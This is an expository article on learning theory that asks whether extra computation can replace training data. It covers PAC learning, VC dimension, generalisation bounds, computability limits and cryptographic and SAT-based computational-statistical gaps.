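# Sample complexity and computational complexity in learning: can computation replace training data?

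## Examples, training time and prediction time

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that work out rules from examples, so that a programmer doesn't have to write the rules by hand. To make a spam filter, for example, such a program uses messages that people have already sorted into spam and not spam to work out a rule for sorting new ones. The program, called the learner, needs computation as well as examples, which somebody has to collect and usually label. Sample complexity measures how many examples a task requires, and computational complexity measures how many steps.

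On some tasks, a learner with few examples has to search for longer than one with many. Theorists have been asking since the 1980s how far this tradeoff goes and whether computation can replace training data. Answering these questions requires a definition of what it means to have learned something.

### What counts as having learned

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of "medium build" in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner does not know those four numbers. It has a list of randomly chosen men, with each man's height and weight (the input) and whether he has a medium build (the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no). From this list it has to produce a rule, called a predictor, for labelling men who are not on the list.

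Each example's input is drawn independently from a probability distribution that the learner does not know. The test error of a predictor is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh draw from the same distribution. Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that using the same distribution rules out any shift between training and use, so an input that was rare in training stays rare, and a predictor can be wrong about it with almost no increase in its test error. The predictor needs only low test error, so it does not have to match the true rule.

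The learner also needs some idea of what the rule might look like, since otherwise it could infer nothing about the remaining examples from the labels it has seen. Theorists express this as a hypothesis class H, a set of predictors that they assume contains a good one. For medium build, H could be all rectangles in the height-weight plane with sides parallel to the axes. Learning is realizable when some hypothesis in H makes no errors. Often no hypothesis does, because two men of the same height and weight might get different labels, and then no rule based on height and weight is perfect. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that H contains a perfect rule and requires only a test error close to that of the best hypothesis in H, however bad that hypothesis is.

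No learner is certain to succeed, because the list might, by bad luck, contain the same height and weight over and over. We therefore accept some probability of failure, δ. Even a representative list is finite and will miss some fine detail of the distribution, so we also accept some test error, ε. A class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some learner, given enough examples, reaches test error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every true rule in the class. In the agnostic version, the learner's test error must come within ε of that of the best hypothesis in H. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that gives the guarantee.

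For the rectangles, Blumer and colleagues analyse a learner that draws the tightest rectangle around the men labelled 1. It needs at most (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 480 men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. Cutting the chance of failure a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the figure only to about 850, because δ is inside a logarithm. Halving the permitted error ε doubles the figure. Huggins (2013), in *Learning Theory*, concludes that in practice the need for accuracy drives up the amount of data more than the risk of an unlucky sample does.

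Choosing the tightest rectangle is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the training examples. This learner is proper because its output lies in H. An improper learner may output any predictor that meets the same standard of error. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) remark that there is nothing wrong with improper learning, and in most applications they are right, because the user wants good predictions and does not care what form the rule takes. Allowing predictors outside H can greatly reduce the computation needed.

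How many examples a class needs depends on how rich it is. For a finite class in the realizable case there is a simple formula, which rests on how unlikely a bad hypothesis is to fit many random examples. ERM succeeds whenever the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ ln(|H| / δ) / ε,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The rectangles are infinitely many, so for them the formula gives nothing, and one needs another way to measure richness.

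That measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are numbers and each hypothesis is an interval that gives the label 1 to points inside it and 0 to points outside. For any two different points, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and each point has an interval that contains it alone, so all four labellings are possible. With three points, the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Intervals therefore have VC dimension 2. Half-planes, which give the label 1 to everything on one side of a straight line, have VC dimension 3, and half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1.

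If a class can label some set of inputs in every possible way, then the labels on half the set do not restrict the labels on the other half. Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from some pathological cases, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that the number of examples required grows in proportion to it. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from sine waves that has an infinite VC dimension and only one parameter, the frequency.

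### Three costs

None of this refers to a computer. Once the learner has to run on one, there are three costs to keep apart:

- the number of examples;
- the training time, which is the number of computing steps from receiving the examples to outputting a predictor;
- the inference cost, which is the number of steps the predictor then takes on one new input.

A definition of efficient learning has to limit prediction time as well as training time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a learner that only stores the examples during training and outputs a predictor that runs ERM on them each time a new input arrives. Its training time is negligible, and its predictions are as good as ERM's. Their definition of runtime therefore puts the same limit on a prediction as on training, and Garivier (2018) includes the same clause in *Machine Learning 6* to prevent learning from being deferred to the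 prediction function. Without some such limit, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, a learner could leave all its computation until prediction, and every class would count as quickly learnable.

A learner is efficient if its training time and prediction time are both polynomial in the size of the problem, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of it. Theorists measure size by the number n of variables in each input, together with 1/ε and 1/δ. The size of a sorting problem is the length of the list, but the number of training examples would be a poor measure for learning, because a learner can always ignore surplus examples, so extra data never makes a task harder. Lecture slides from the University of Washington explain the requirement for ε with the example that going from 5% error to 4% should not take an exponential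 increase in computation.

Whether a learner is efficient also depends on which of these quantities grows. Suppose the labels in the rectangle example are noisy. In the plane, at most four examples determine a tightest rectangle, so a learner can try every group of up to four and keep the rectangle with the fewest errors. This takes time polynomial in the number of examples. In n dimensions, the groups contain up to 2n examples and the exponent grows with n, so the method is efficient for any fixed dimension but impractical at n = 100.

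### A problem where all three costs are small

Suppose each input is a string of n bits, x₁ to xₙ. A literal is a condition on one bit, either "xᵢ is 1" or "xᵢ is 0". The unknown rule is an AND of literals, so it labels an input 1 exactly when every literal on a fixed list holds. For example, the bits could record which symptoms a patient has, and the label could record whether the patient has a disease. The learner knows the rule has this form but not which literals are on the list.

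The algorithm starts with a list of all 2n literals, including contradictory pairs. For each example labelled 1, it removes every literal that the example contradicts. It skips the examples labelled 0. The remaining literals form the predictor.

Suppose n = 3 and the true rule is "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0". The first positive example, 101, contradicts "x₁ is 0", "x₂ is 1" and "x₃ is 0", so the algorithm strikes those out and keeps "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1". The next positive example, 100, contradicts "x₃ is 1". The algorithm strikes that out too, which leaves only the true rule.

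The algorithm works because a literal in the true rule holds on every positive example, so the algorithm never strikes it out. The surviving list therefore contains the whole true rule, perhaps with some extra conditions. These can make it too strict but never too lenient, so it labels every negative example 0. It also labels every positive training example 1, because the algorithm has struck out every literal that fails on one of them. It therefore makes no training errors and is an ERM hypothesis.

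Suppose n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Each variable can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ rules, plus one that always answers 0. The natural logarithm of that number is about 109.9, and ln(1/δ) adds 4.6. Dividing the sum by ε gives about 2,290 examples, out of some 10³⁰ possible inputs. Training on m examples takes about mn steps, here 229,000, which is trivial for a computer. Once the learner has seen a positive example, each prediction checks at most 100 literals.

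The figure of 2,290 is an upper bound, and the true sample complexity may well be lower. This class has VC dimension n, so a lower bound from Blumer and colleagues shows that no learner, however slow, can give the guarantee with 88 examples or fewer. A learner with unlimited computation therefore needs between 89 and 2,290 examples.

A cruder way to do ERM is to test every rule in the class against every example. This takes around 10⁵¹ tests but has the same guarantee from the same 2,290 examples, because the formula only requires a hypothesis that fits them. The striking-out method is fast because the structure of ANDs lets the learner judge each literal on its own.

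The algorithm's speed also depends on the realizable assumption. A single negative example wrongly labelled 1 can make the algorithm delete a literal that belongs to the true rule, and it cannot restore that literal later. In the agnostic case the finite-class bound rises to 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 92,000 examples. This is a fortyfold increase but still manageable, whereas the computation becomes much harder. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that, unless P = NP, no algorithm with runtime polynomial in m and n can always find the AND with the fewest training errors. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which few computer scientists believe. Finding the AND with the fewest training errors is ERM, and hardness of ERM does not by itself make a class hard to learn, because a learner might reach low test error by another method.

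### Where the question came from

The striking-out algorithm goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), the paper that introduced PAC learning. Valiant's more general version learns a rule that is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most k literals, by striking out whole clauses. It uses only positive examples, and with k = 1 it becomes the algorithm above.

Valiant included runtime in his definition of learnability. A class was learnable only if some algorithm could learn it in a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables, the size of the rule and a parameter h. This parameter set both ε and δ, since the error and the probability of failure each had to be at most 1/h. Because fetching an example takes at least one step, the limit on steps also limited the number of examples, so the definition gave little reason to ask about trading one for the other.

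Vapnik and Chervonenkis had taken a statistical approach to learning in work published in 1971. They studied how many examples must be drawn before the observed error rates of all the hypotheses in a class are close to their true values, and they set no limit on the time a learner could spend choosing among those hypotheses. Huggins describes the result as two flavours of learning theory, a statistical one that puts less emphasis on computational efficiency and a computational one that focuses on little else.

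Blumer and colleagues first defined learnability with no restriction on the learner, which did not even have to be computable. To show that a suitable learner exists, they imagine all the hypotheses arranged in some order and take the first that fits the examples. They then added the requirement that training and evaluating the hypothesis on a new point each take polynomial time. Stating the two requirements separately made it possible to study how they relate, and the paper's closing section suggested that there may be "interesting general trade-offs" between the number of examples and the effort of finding a hypothesis that fits them. Blanc and colleagues trace this line of research to that passage. Theorists have since constructed classes on which, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, every fast learner needs more examples than a slow one.

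## Why generalisation bounds do not mention runtime

A generalisation bound limits how far a predictor's test error can exceed its error on the training examples. The finite-class formula, m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε, is one of the simplest, and its proof shows why the learner's runtime does not appear in it.

### The proof for a finite class

Assume the realizable case, and call a hypothesis bad if its test error is above ε.

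1. A bad hypothesis is right on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it is right on all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
3. The class contains at most |H| bad hypotheses. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances, so some bad hypothesis fits all m examples with probability at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
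4. Because 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The bound does not depend on runtime because line 3 concerns only the class and the random examples, and it covers every bad hypothesis at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no bad hypothesis fits the examples, so every hypothesis that does fit has test error at most ε. The learner only has to output one of these, and the guarantee holds however long it takes to find one, even if it picks the one with the highest test error. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) accordingly states the result for any procedure that outputs a hypothesis in agreement with all the examples, whatever its speed.

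For a single hypothesis chosen before anyone saw the data, line 2 would suffice, and with ε = δ = 0.01, 461 examples would be enough to expose a bad one. The bound adds ln|H|/ε examples because the learner may choose its hypothesis after seeing the data, by any method.

### Infinite classes

In an infinite class, the sum in line 3 can have infinitely many terms. Counting labellings instead of hypotheses avoids this, because two hypotheses that label the relevant points the same way can count as one. For example, intervals can label 20 points on a line in only 211 of about a million possible ways. In general, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways when m ≥ d, so the number grows only polynomially with m.

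The proof uses a second sample of m fresh examples. A hypothesis with high test error that happens to fit the first sample will probably make errors on the second. Suppose it makes k errors on the 2m points together. If the points are split at random into two samples of m, the probability that all k errors land in the second is at most 2^(−k), the probability of k heads in a row. The last step adds up this bound over all the ways the class can label the 2m points, and the number of those labellings takes the place of |H|.

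Blumer and colleagues give the result with explicit constants. In the realizable case, any learner that outputs a hypothesis in the class that fits the examples succeeds with

m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. Rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4, so with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this comes to about 5,130. The tightest-rectangle learner needed only about 480. Some of the difference comes from generous constants, but the larger figure also covers every rectangle that fits, including the loosest.

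### Why unlimited computation does not help

The upper bound leaves open whether a better algorithm or a longer runtime could allow learning from far fewer examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that for ε ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/100 and VC dimension d ≥ 2, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, however long it runs.

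The proof starts with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains only about (d − 1)/4 that fall on these rare inputs, so a typical sample misses at least half of them. A coin flip decides the true label of each rare input, which is a valid learning problem because the class contains every possible labelling. The learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. For a typical sample, it therefore mislabels an average of at least a quarter of the rare inputs, and that quarter has total probability 2ε.

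The test error is therefore at least 2ε on average. It cannot exceed 8ε, because only the labels of the rare inputs are in doubt, so it must be above ε in more than one case in seven. That is often enough to violate the guarantee, even allowing for the samples that cover more than half of the rare inputs. Some fixed rule must be at least as bad for the learner as the average over coin flips.

More computation cannot help here, because the examples contain no information about the missing labels. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues point out that the bound holds even for algorithms with unlimited computation and for improper learners.

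For ANDs of literals over 1,000 bits, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is 625 examples and the finite-class formula gives about 22,065. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of bits. The striking-out algorithm therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than any other learner, even one with unlimited computation.

For classes in general, the bounds in the realizable case differ by a factor of about ln(1/ε). Hanneke (2015) removed this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* with a learner that takes a majority vote among many ERM predictors. In the agnostic case, ERM needs on the order of d/ε² examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that, for every VC dimension, some classes require that many even when each input has a single fixed label.

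The lower bound relies on the worst possible distribution, which may be one that no realistic source of data could produce. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a class of rules for which this matters. They fix an exponentially large set of bit strings, and the class contains every rule that gives the label 0 outside the set. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the set, so ordinary PAC learning takes exponentially many examples. But they choose the set so that any efficient process for generating inputs rarely produces strings from it, apart from a limited number that the process could have stored in advance. If the examples come from such a process, polynomially many are enough, because a learner can memorise the labels it has seen and answer 0 everywhere else. This learner is fast, and the reduction in examples comes from computational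 limits on the source of the data.

### Programs of 1,000 bits

The finite-class bound also applies to very rich classes, such as all predictors computable by programs of at most 1,000 bits (125 characters of text). Each program has a fixed time limit per input, and its answer counts as 0 if it runs out of time. A trial-division test for prime numbers takes fewer than 100 characters of Python, so the class includes a test that works for numbers small enough to check within the limit.

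There are 2^1001 − 1 such programs, counting the empty one. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693.8, and ln(1/δ) adds 4.6 when δ = 0.01. Dividing the sum by ε = 0.01 gives about 70,000 examples. If any of the programs computes the true rule, that many examples are enough to find a predictor that is at least 99% accurate, with 99% confidence.

This figure cannot be much lower. If 200 of the 1,000 bits hold the instructions for looking up an entry in a table, the other 800 can hold any labels for 800 inputs. The VC dimension is therefore at least 800, and the lower bound is about 2,500 examples.

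Plain search tests each of the about 2 × 10^301 programs against the data. A computer that had tested 10^18 programs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. Faster methods work for some short programs, but other short programs compute pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that no fast algorithm can distinguish their outputs from coin flips.

Servedio draws the same conclusion for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class of all circuits of a given polynomial size, because the number required grows only with the length of a circuit's description. The only difficulty is finding a circuit that fits the examples.

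Limiting the search can change the bound. Suppose a learner can test only 10^18 programs, from a list fixed before the examples were collected. Line 3 of the proof then sums over only that list, and about 4,600 examples are enough to trust any program on it that fits them. But if the list is a random selection, it contains only about one in every 10^283 programs, and probably none that fits the examples.

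Choosing the list well would therefore save both search and examples. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained language model to propose programs, then run each one on held-out examples and keep the best. With 200 labelled examples, their method often recovered the exact rule on tasks that included variants of primality testing. The language model had learned about programs from its own training data, so computation alone does not explain the saving.

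### Learners that no computer can run

Searching the time-limited programs would take far too long to be practical, but it would end. Without the time limit, the search might never end, because no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever produce an answer. This is the halting problem, and it affects the number of examples needed as well as the search.

*Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) considers the class of all rules that some program computes on every input. This class has infinite VC dimension, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every rule. The learner instead draws examples until it meets a stopping condition. A bound on the number of examples might still be possible if it depends on the true rule, and it would hold for every distribution of inputs.

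An idealised learner achieves this. It puts all programs in a list and tests program number i on

m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6))/ε

examples, rounded up. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first program has to pass 511 tests and the millionth 3,274. The proof is the finite-class argument with the permitted failure δ divided unequally: program i gets a share proportional to 1/i², and the shares add up to δ. The learner outputs the first program that passes. If the true rule is number i* on the list, the learner never needs more than m(i*) examples, whatever the distribution.

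To do this, the learner has to skip the programs that never halt, and no algorithm can identify all of them. A computable learner can instead run all the programs in parallel and stop as soon as one passes its tests, and Soloveichik proves that this works. But the correct program may be very slow, and the learner can't wait for it indefinitely because it can't distinguish a slow program from one that never halts. It therefore moves on to programs further down the list, which need more examples.

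No computable learner for this class can avoid the problem. For each one, there is a computable rule such that, with ε = δ = 0.01 and for any number m, some distribution of inputs makes the learner draw more than m examples with probability 96%. Soloveichik constructs a rule that contains a copy of the learner. Each input encodes a value of m and a place in a finite list of inputs. The rule simulates the learner on every possible labelling of that list, finds the labelling that most often makes it draw more than m examples, and gives the input its label from that labelling. A learner that stopped early would have to guess the labels of inputs it had not seen, as in the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. The construction does not work against the idealised learner, because that learner is uncomputable and a computable rule cannot simulate it.

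In this case, limiting computation increases the number of examples needed, and no finite number compensates for the limit across all distributions. But Soloveichik does not analyse computing time, so the result does not compare fast learners with slow ones.

Computability also matters for classes of finite VC dimension. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) notes that ordinary PAC learning does not require a learner that a computer can run. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues proposed that both the learner and its predictors should be computable. Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues report in *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) that finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability under this requirement. Sterkenburg (2022) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no computable learner can learn, even improperly. Its hypotheses are simple, each giving the label 1 to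 only finitely many whole numbers, and a program can check whether a given hypothesis belongs to the class.

If a class has VC dimension k, then for any k + 1 inputs there is a labelling that no hypothesis in the class produces. Delle Rose and colleagues define the effective VC dimension as the smallest k for which a program can find such a labelling for any k + 1 inputs. They prove that a class has a computable learner exactly when this number is finite. In Sterkenburg's class such labellings exist, but no program can always find them, however large k is.

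Delle Rose and colleagues also found a class for which computable learners need far more examples if they must output a member of the class. Computable proper learners for it exist, but as the permitted error shrinks, the number of examples they need grows too fast for any computable function to bound. An uncomputable learner that runs ERM needs only polynomially many. So does a computable improper learner, because the class lies inside a larger one of finite VC dimension on which ERM is computable.

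### Bounds that depend on the algorithm

Some bounds do depend on how the learner found its predictor. For example, the figure of 480 applies to the tightest rectangle but not to other rectangles that fit. The best-known modern examples concern stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks. SGD repeatedly picks a training example and slightly changes the predictor's parameters to reduce the loss on that example. The loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions.

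Hardt, Recht and Singer derived such a bound in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016) from the stability of SGD, meaning how little its output changes when one training example changes. If SGD is run on two datasets of m examples that differ in only one, each step picks the differing example with probability 1/m. When that happens, the two sets of parameters move apart by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters. If the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough, the other steps never move them further apart. After T steps their expected distance is at most 2αLT/m, so their losses on any input differ by at most 2αL²T/m on average. This also bounds the expected gap between training loss and test loss, because swapping an example out of the training set changes the expected loss on it by at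 most that much.

This bound includes the number of steps T, but only through its product with the step size α, so it does not measure runtime. A thousand steps of size 0.1 and ten thousand steps of size 0.01 give the same guarantee, although the second run takes ten times the computation. The product measures how far the parameters could have moved. The bound also limits only the gap between the two losses. Training for longer loosens the bound but usually lowers the training loss, so the bound does not show whether the extra steps help, nor does it show that a faster learner would need more examples.

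An efficient algorithm can also help prove a better sample bound. Mahdavi (2014), in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*, designed a variant of SGD that exponentially improves sample complexity when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The learner also has to know its target test loss in advance, so the saving depends on extra assumptions as well as on the algorithm.

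Lower bounds for a particular algorithm bear more directly on runtime. Suppose an input has 100 bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in ten secret positions is odd. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible rules, so by the finite-class formula 141 examples are enough for test error 1/4 with δ = 0.01, if the learner can search without limit. Singhal and colleagues analyse a version of SGD that adjusts one parameter at a time, uses fresh examples at every step and rounds each example's contribution to b bits. To reach the same test error reliably, it needs on the order of √N / 2^b examples, where N is the number of rules and √N is about four million.

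This is a weakness of that version of SGD, because another fast method does far better. As Servedio explains, each labelled example is a linear equation whose unknowns represent whether each position belongs to the secret set, and in which only whether a sum is odd or even matters. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a solution in polynomial time. The solution may use more than ten positions, so the formula has to cover all 2^100 sets of positions, but that raises the requirement only to 296 examples. Analysing one algorithm is therefore not enough to show that every fast learner needs more examples than a slow one.

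## When a fast learner needs more examples than a slow one

On some problems, no polynomial-time learner succeeds, however many examples it gets, while on others one can succeed but needs more examples than a learner with unlimited computation would. Theorists call this difference in the number of examples a computational-statistical gap. Extra data can make up for limited computation only on the second kind of problem.

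### Problems that stay hard with any amount of data

Learning a pseudorandom function is the standard example of a problem that extra data does not make easy. A family of these functions contains one for each seed, a secret string of bits, and anyone who knows the seed can compute the function quickly. Without the seed, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random member of the family from a function whose outputs are independent coin flips, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

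If the seed has 128 bits, the family has at most 2^128 functions, so by the finite-class formula about 1,870 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A learner with unlimited computing time can try every seed until one fits the examples.

Suppose an efficient learner could also reach 5% test error on random inputs. Then we could run it on examples of an unknown function and check its predictor on fresh inputs. If the function came from the family, the predictor would be right about 95% of the time. If the labels were coin flips, it would be right about half the time, because the examples contain no information about the labels of unseen inputs. This test would quickly tell the two cases apart, which contradicts the definition. The argument holds for any number of examples a polynomial-time learner has time to read.

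Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on more than a negligible fraction of inputs. The function behind RSA encryption is a well-known candidate for a one-way function.

Valiant's 1984 paper noted that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant later showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that much simpler classes such as Boolean formulas are hard too, and many theorists suspect the same of noisy parities. As Blanc and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, a hardness result needs only a lower bound. Proving a gap also requires an upper bound, which means an efficient learner that succeeds given enough examples.

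Even if the best known fast algorithm needs more examples than a learner with unlimited computing time, this does not prove that every fast algorithm does. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) gives the example of rules over n variables that are an OR of k ANDs, for a fixed k. A learner with unlimited computing time needs a number of examples roughly proportional to kn. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. The usual fast algorithm therefore searches a larger class, whose VC dimension is about n^k, and needs correspondingly more examples. But another fast algorithm might need fewer.

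### Hiding a key in the examples

Decatur and colleagues constructed the first classes for which a fast learner provably needs more examples than a slow one, assuming that one-way functions exist. Each rule in these classes has two parts. The first takes its labels from a pseudorandom function, and the second contains an encoding of that function's seed, spread so thinly that collecting it takes many examples.

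A learner with unlimited computation can ignore the second part. It tries every seed against a modest number of examples from the first part and keeps one that fits. An efficient learner cannot carry out this search, so it has to collect the seed from the second part. Once it has enough examples to recover the seed, it can compute the first part easily.

The encoding has to prevent a learner that has most of the seed's bits from guessing the rest, which it could do if the bits appeared one by one. Decatur and colleagues therefore mix the seed with random bits before encoding it, so that a small constant fraction of the encoded bits contains no information about the seed. The code also corrects errors, so a learner can recover the seed from a copy with a few wrong bits.

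For every polynomial p(n) ≥ n, there is a class that a learner with unlimited computation can learn from on the order of n/ε examples, while an efficient learner needs on the order of p(n)/ε. If p(n) = n³ and n = 100, the efficient learner needs about ten thousand times as many examples, ignoring constant factors.

These rules are fairly complicated circuits. In *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, Servedio (1998) found gaps for simpler rules called decision lists. A decision list is a chain of simple tests, such as "if x₃ is 1, answer 0; otherwise, if x₇ is 0, answer 1; otherwise, answer 0".

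Each rule in Servedio's class has a secret key. An input is useful if it begins with an encrypted copy of the key. The label of a useful input is one bit of an encoding of the key, and the rest of the input determines which bit. All other inputs are labelled 0. A learner with unlimited computation needs only one example labelled 1, because it can decrypt the key by trying every possibility. It draws 20/ε examples, and if none of them is labelled 1, it answers 0 everywhere, which is then almost certainly accurate enough.

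An efficient learner sees the same encrypted key but cannot decrypt it, so it gets only one bit from each useful example. To prove that it needs many useful examples, Servedio divides the key into short subkeys, encrypts each separately and encodes each with an error-correcting code. If an efficient learner reached low test error from a small sample, we could apply its predictor to every useful input, obtain a copy of the encoded subkeys with a few errors, and decode at least two-thirds of them. But a small sample contains bits from at most a third of the subkeys, so the learner would have decrypted at least another third with no help from the labels, which is impossible if the encryption is one-way.

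A learner with unlimited computation therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples, whatever n is, while an efficient learner needs almost n/ε. About n/ε examples are also enough for an efficient learner, because it can easily find a decision list of the right shape that fits the data, and there are only 2^n such lists.

Servedio's second construction gives a larger gap by using decision lists whose tests can each check up to k bits. It relies on a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Each useful example reveals one bit of the long string. Suppose n = 200 and k = 3. The key has 100 bits, and the generator stretches it to 161,700 bits, one for each set of three positions out of 100. With ε = 0.05, the unlimited learner needs at most 400 examples, and 30% of inputs in Servedio's hard distribution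 are useful. An efficient learner with 134,750 examples will have seen at most about a quarter of the long string, and if the generator is secure at this size, it can only guess the rest. Its test error is then above 10%. In general, the efficient learner needs on the order of n^k/ε examples, so the gap is within a logarithmic factor of the largest possible for these lists.

Researchers later found gaps for less artificial classes, including halfspaces over sparse vectors, but they still assumed that certain problems are hard on random instances. Blanc and colleagues needed only the weaker assumption that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer.

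### A class built from satisfiability

The best-known problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula that combines n true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

Blanc and colleagues turn each formula φ into a rule. If φ has 1,000 variables, its first satisfying assignment in dictionary order is a string of 1,000 bits. An error-correcting code turns this into a longer string, say of 2,000 bits, so that the assignment can be recovered even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong. Each input to the rule is a formula and a position between 1 and 2,000. If the formula is φ, the label is the bit at that position in the encoded assignment. For any other formula, the label is 0. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the rule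 always answers 0.

This class has VC dimension 1. A single input can have either label, as long as the encoded solution has a 1 at that position, but no two inputs can have all four combinations of labels. If the two inputs contain different formulas, no rule labels both 1. If they contain the same formula, that formula's rule gives them one fixed pair of labels and every other rule labels both 0, so at most two of the four combinations occur.

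For a slow learner, 90 examples are enough for any n when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Any example labelled 1 contains φ, so the learner can find the solution by trying all 2^n assignments, and it then knows the rule exactly. If no example is labelled 1, the learner answers 0 everywhere.

A fast learner can memorise the inputs labelled 1 and answer 0 on everything else. The true rule gives the label 1 to at most 2,000 inputs, so there are at most 2^2000 sets the learner could memorise. By the finite-class formula, about 27,800 examples are enough. In general, the number of examples and the training time both grow in proportion to n.

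What remains is to show that no fast learner can manage with very few examples. Suppose one could, using m of them. We could then use it to decide whether any formula φ has a solution:

1. Choose m random positions in the encoded solution.
2. The bits at those positions are unknown, so go through all 2^m possible guesses.
3. For each guess, run the learner on the m inputs with the guessed bits as labels.
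4. Apply the resulting predictor to φ at every position, which gives a full-length string.
5. Decode the string and check whether the result satisfies φ.

If φ has a solution, one of the guesses is right. The learner then has genuine examples, so its predictor will probably be wrong at only a few positions. Decoding removes those errors, and step 5 finds the solution. If φ has no solution, step 5 never succeeds, so the procedure never wrongly answers "yes".

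With m examples, the procedure takes about 2^m times as long as the learner. Ten examples allow only 1,024 guesses, so a fast learner would give a fast algorithm for SAT. With 1,000 examples there are 2^1000 guesses, as many as there are assignments to try, so the argument proves nothing. This is expected, because a learner can succeed by memorising when it has a few times n/ε examples.

The full theorem replaces SAT with a problem whose solutions can be longer, up to p(n) bits for an instance of n bits. It uses the class NTIME(T), which contains the problems where a machine can check a "yes" answer in about T steps if it has the right hint. For every suitable p(n) ≥ n, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 with three properties:

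1. An unlimited learner can learn it from O(1/ε) examples in time 2^O(p(n)).
2. If some learner reaches a certain fixed test error with m examples in time t, then a randomised algorithm can solve every problem in NTIME(p(n)) in time 2^O(m) · t, apart from smaller factors.
3. A fast learner can learn it with O(p(n)/ε) examples in time O(p(n)/ε).

The second property also covers improper learners, and each rule is simple enough to write as a decision tree of size O(p(n)).

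### An equivalence with RP versus NP

RP is the class of problems solvable by a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that may sometimes miss a "yes" but never gives a false one. The procedure above errs only in this way. If RP ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time learner can learn the SAT class from O(log n) examples, because the procedure would then need only 2^O(log n) guesses, which is polynomial in n.

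Pitt and Valiant observed a converse in 1988. If RP = NP, an efficient learner can run ERM on every class whose rules an efficient program can list using a solver for some NP problem. This covers nearly all the classes theorists study. An efficient learner could then match the sample complexity of one with unlimited computation, up to a constant factor.

The SAT class is one of these, and its VC dimension is 1. Any bound that depends only on the VC dimension is therefore a constant for this class, and log n eventually exceeds it. So RP = NP if and only if efficient learners can learn all such classes from a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension and the required accuracy.

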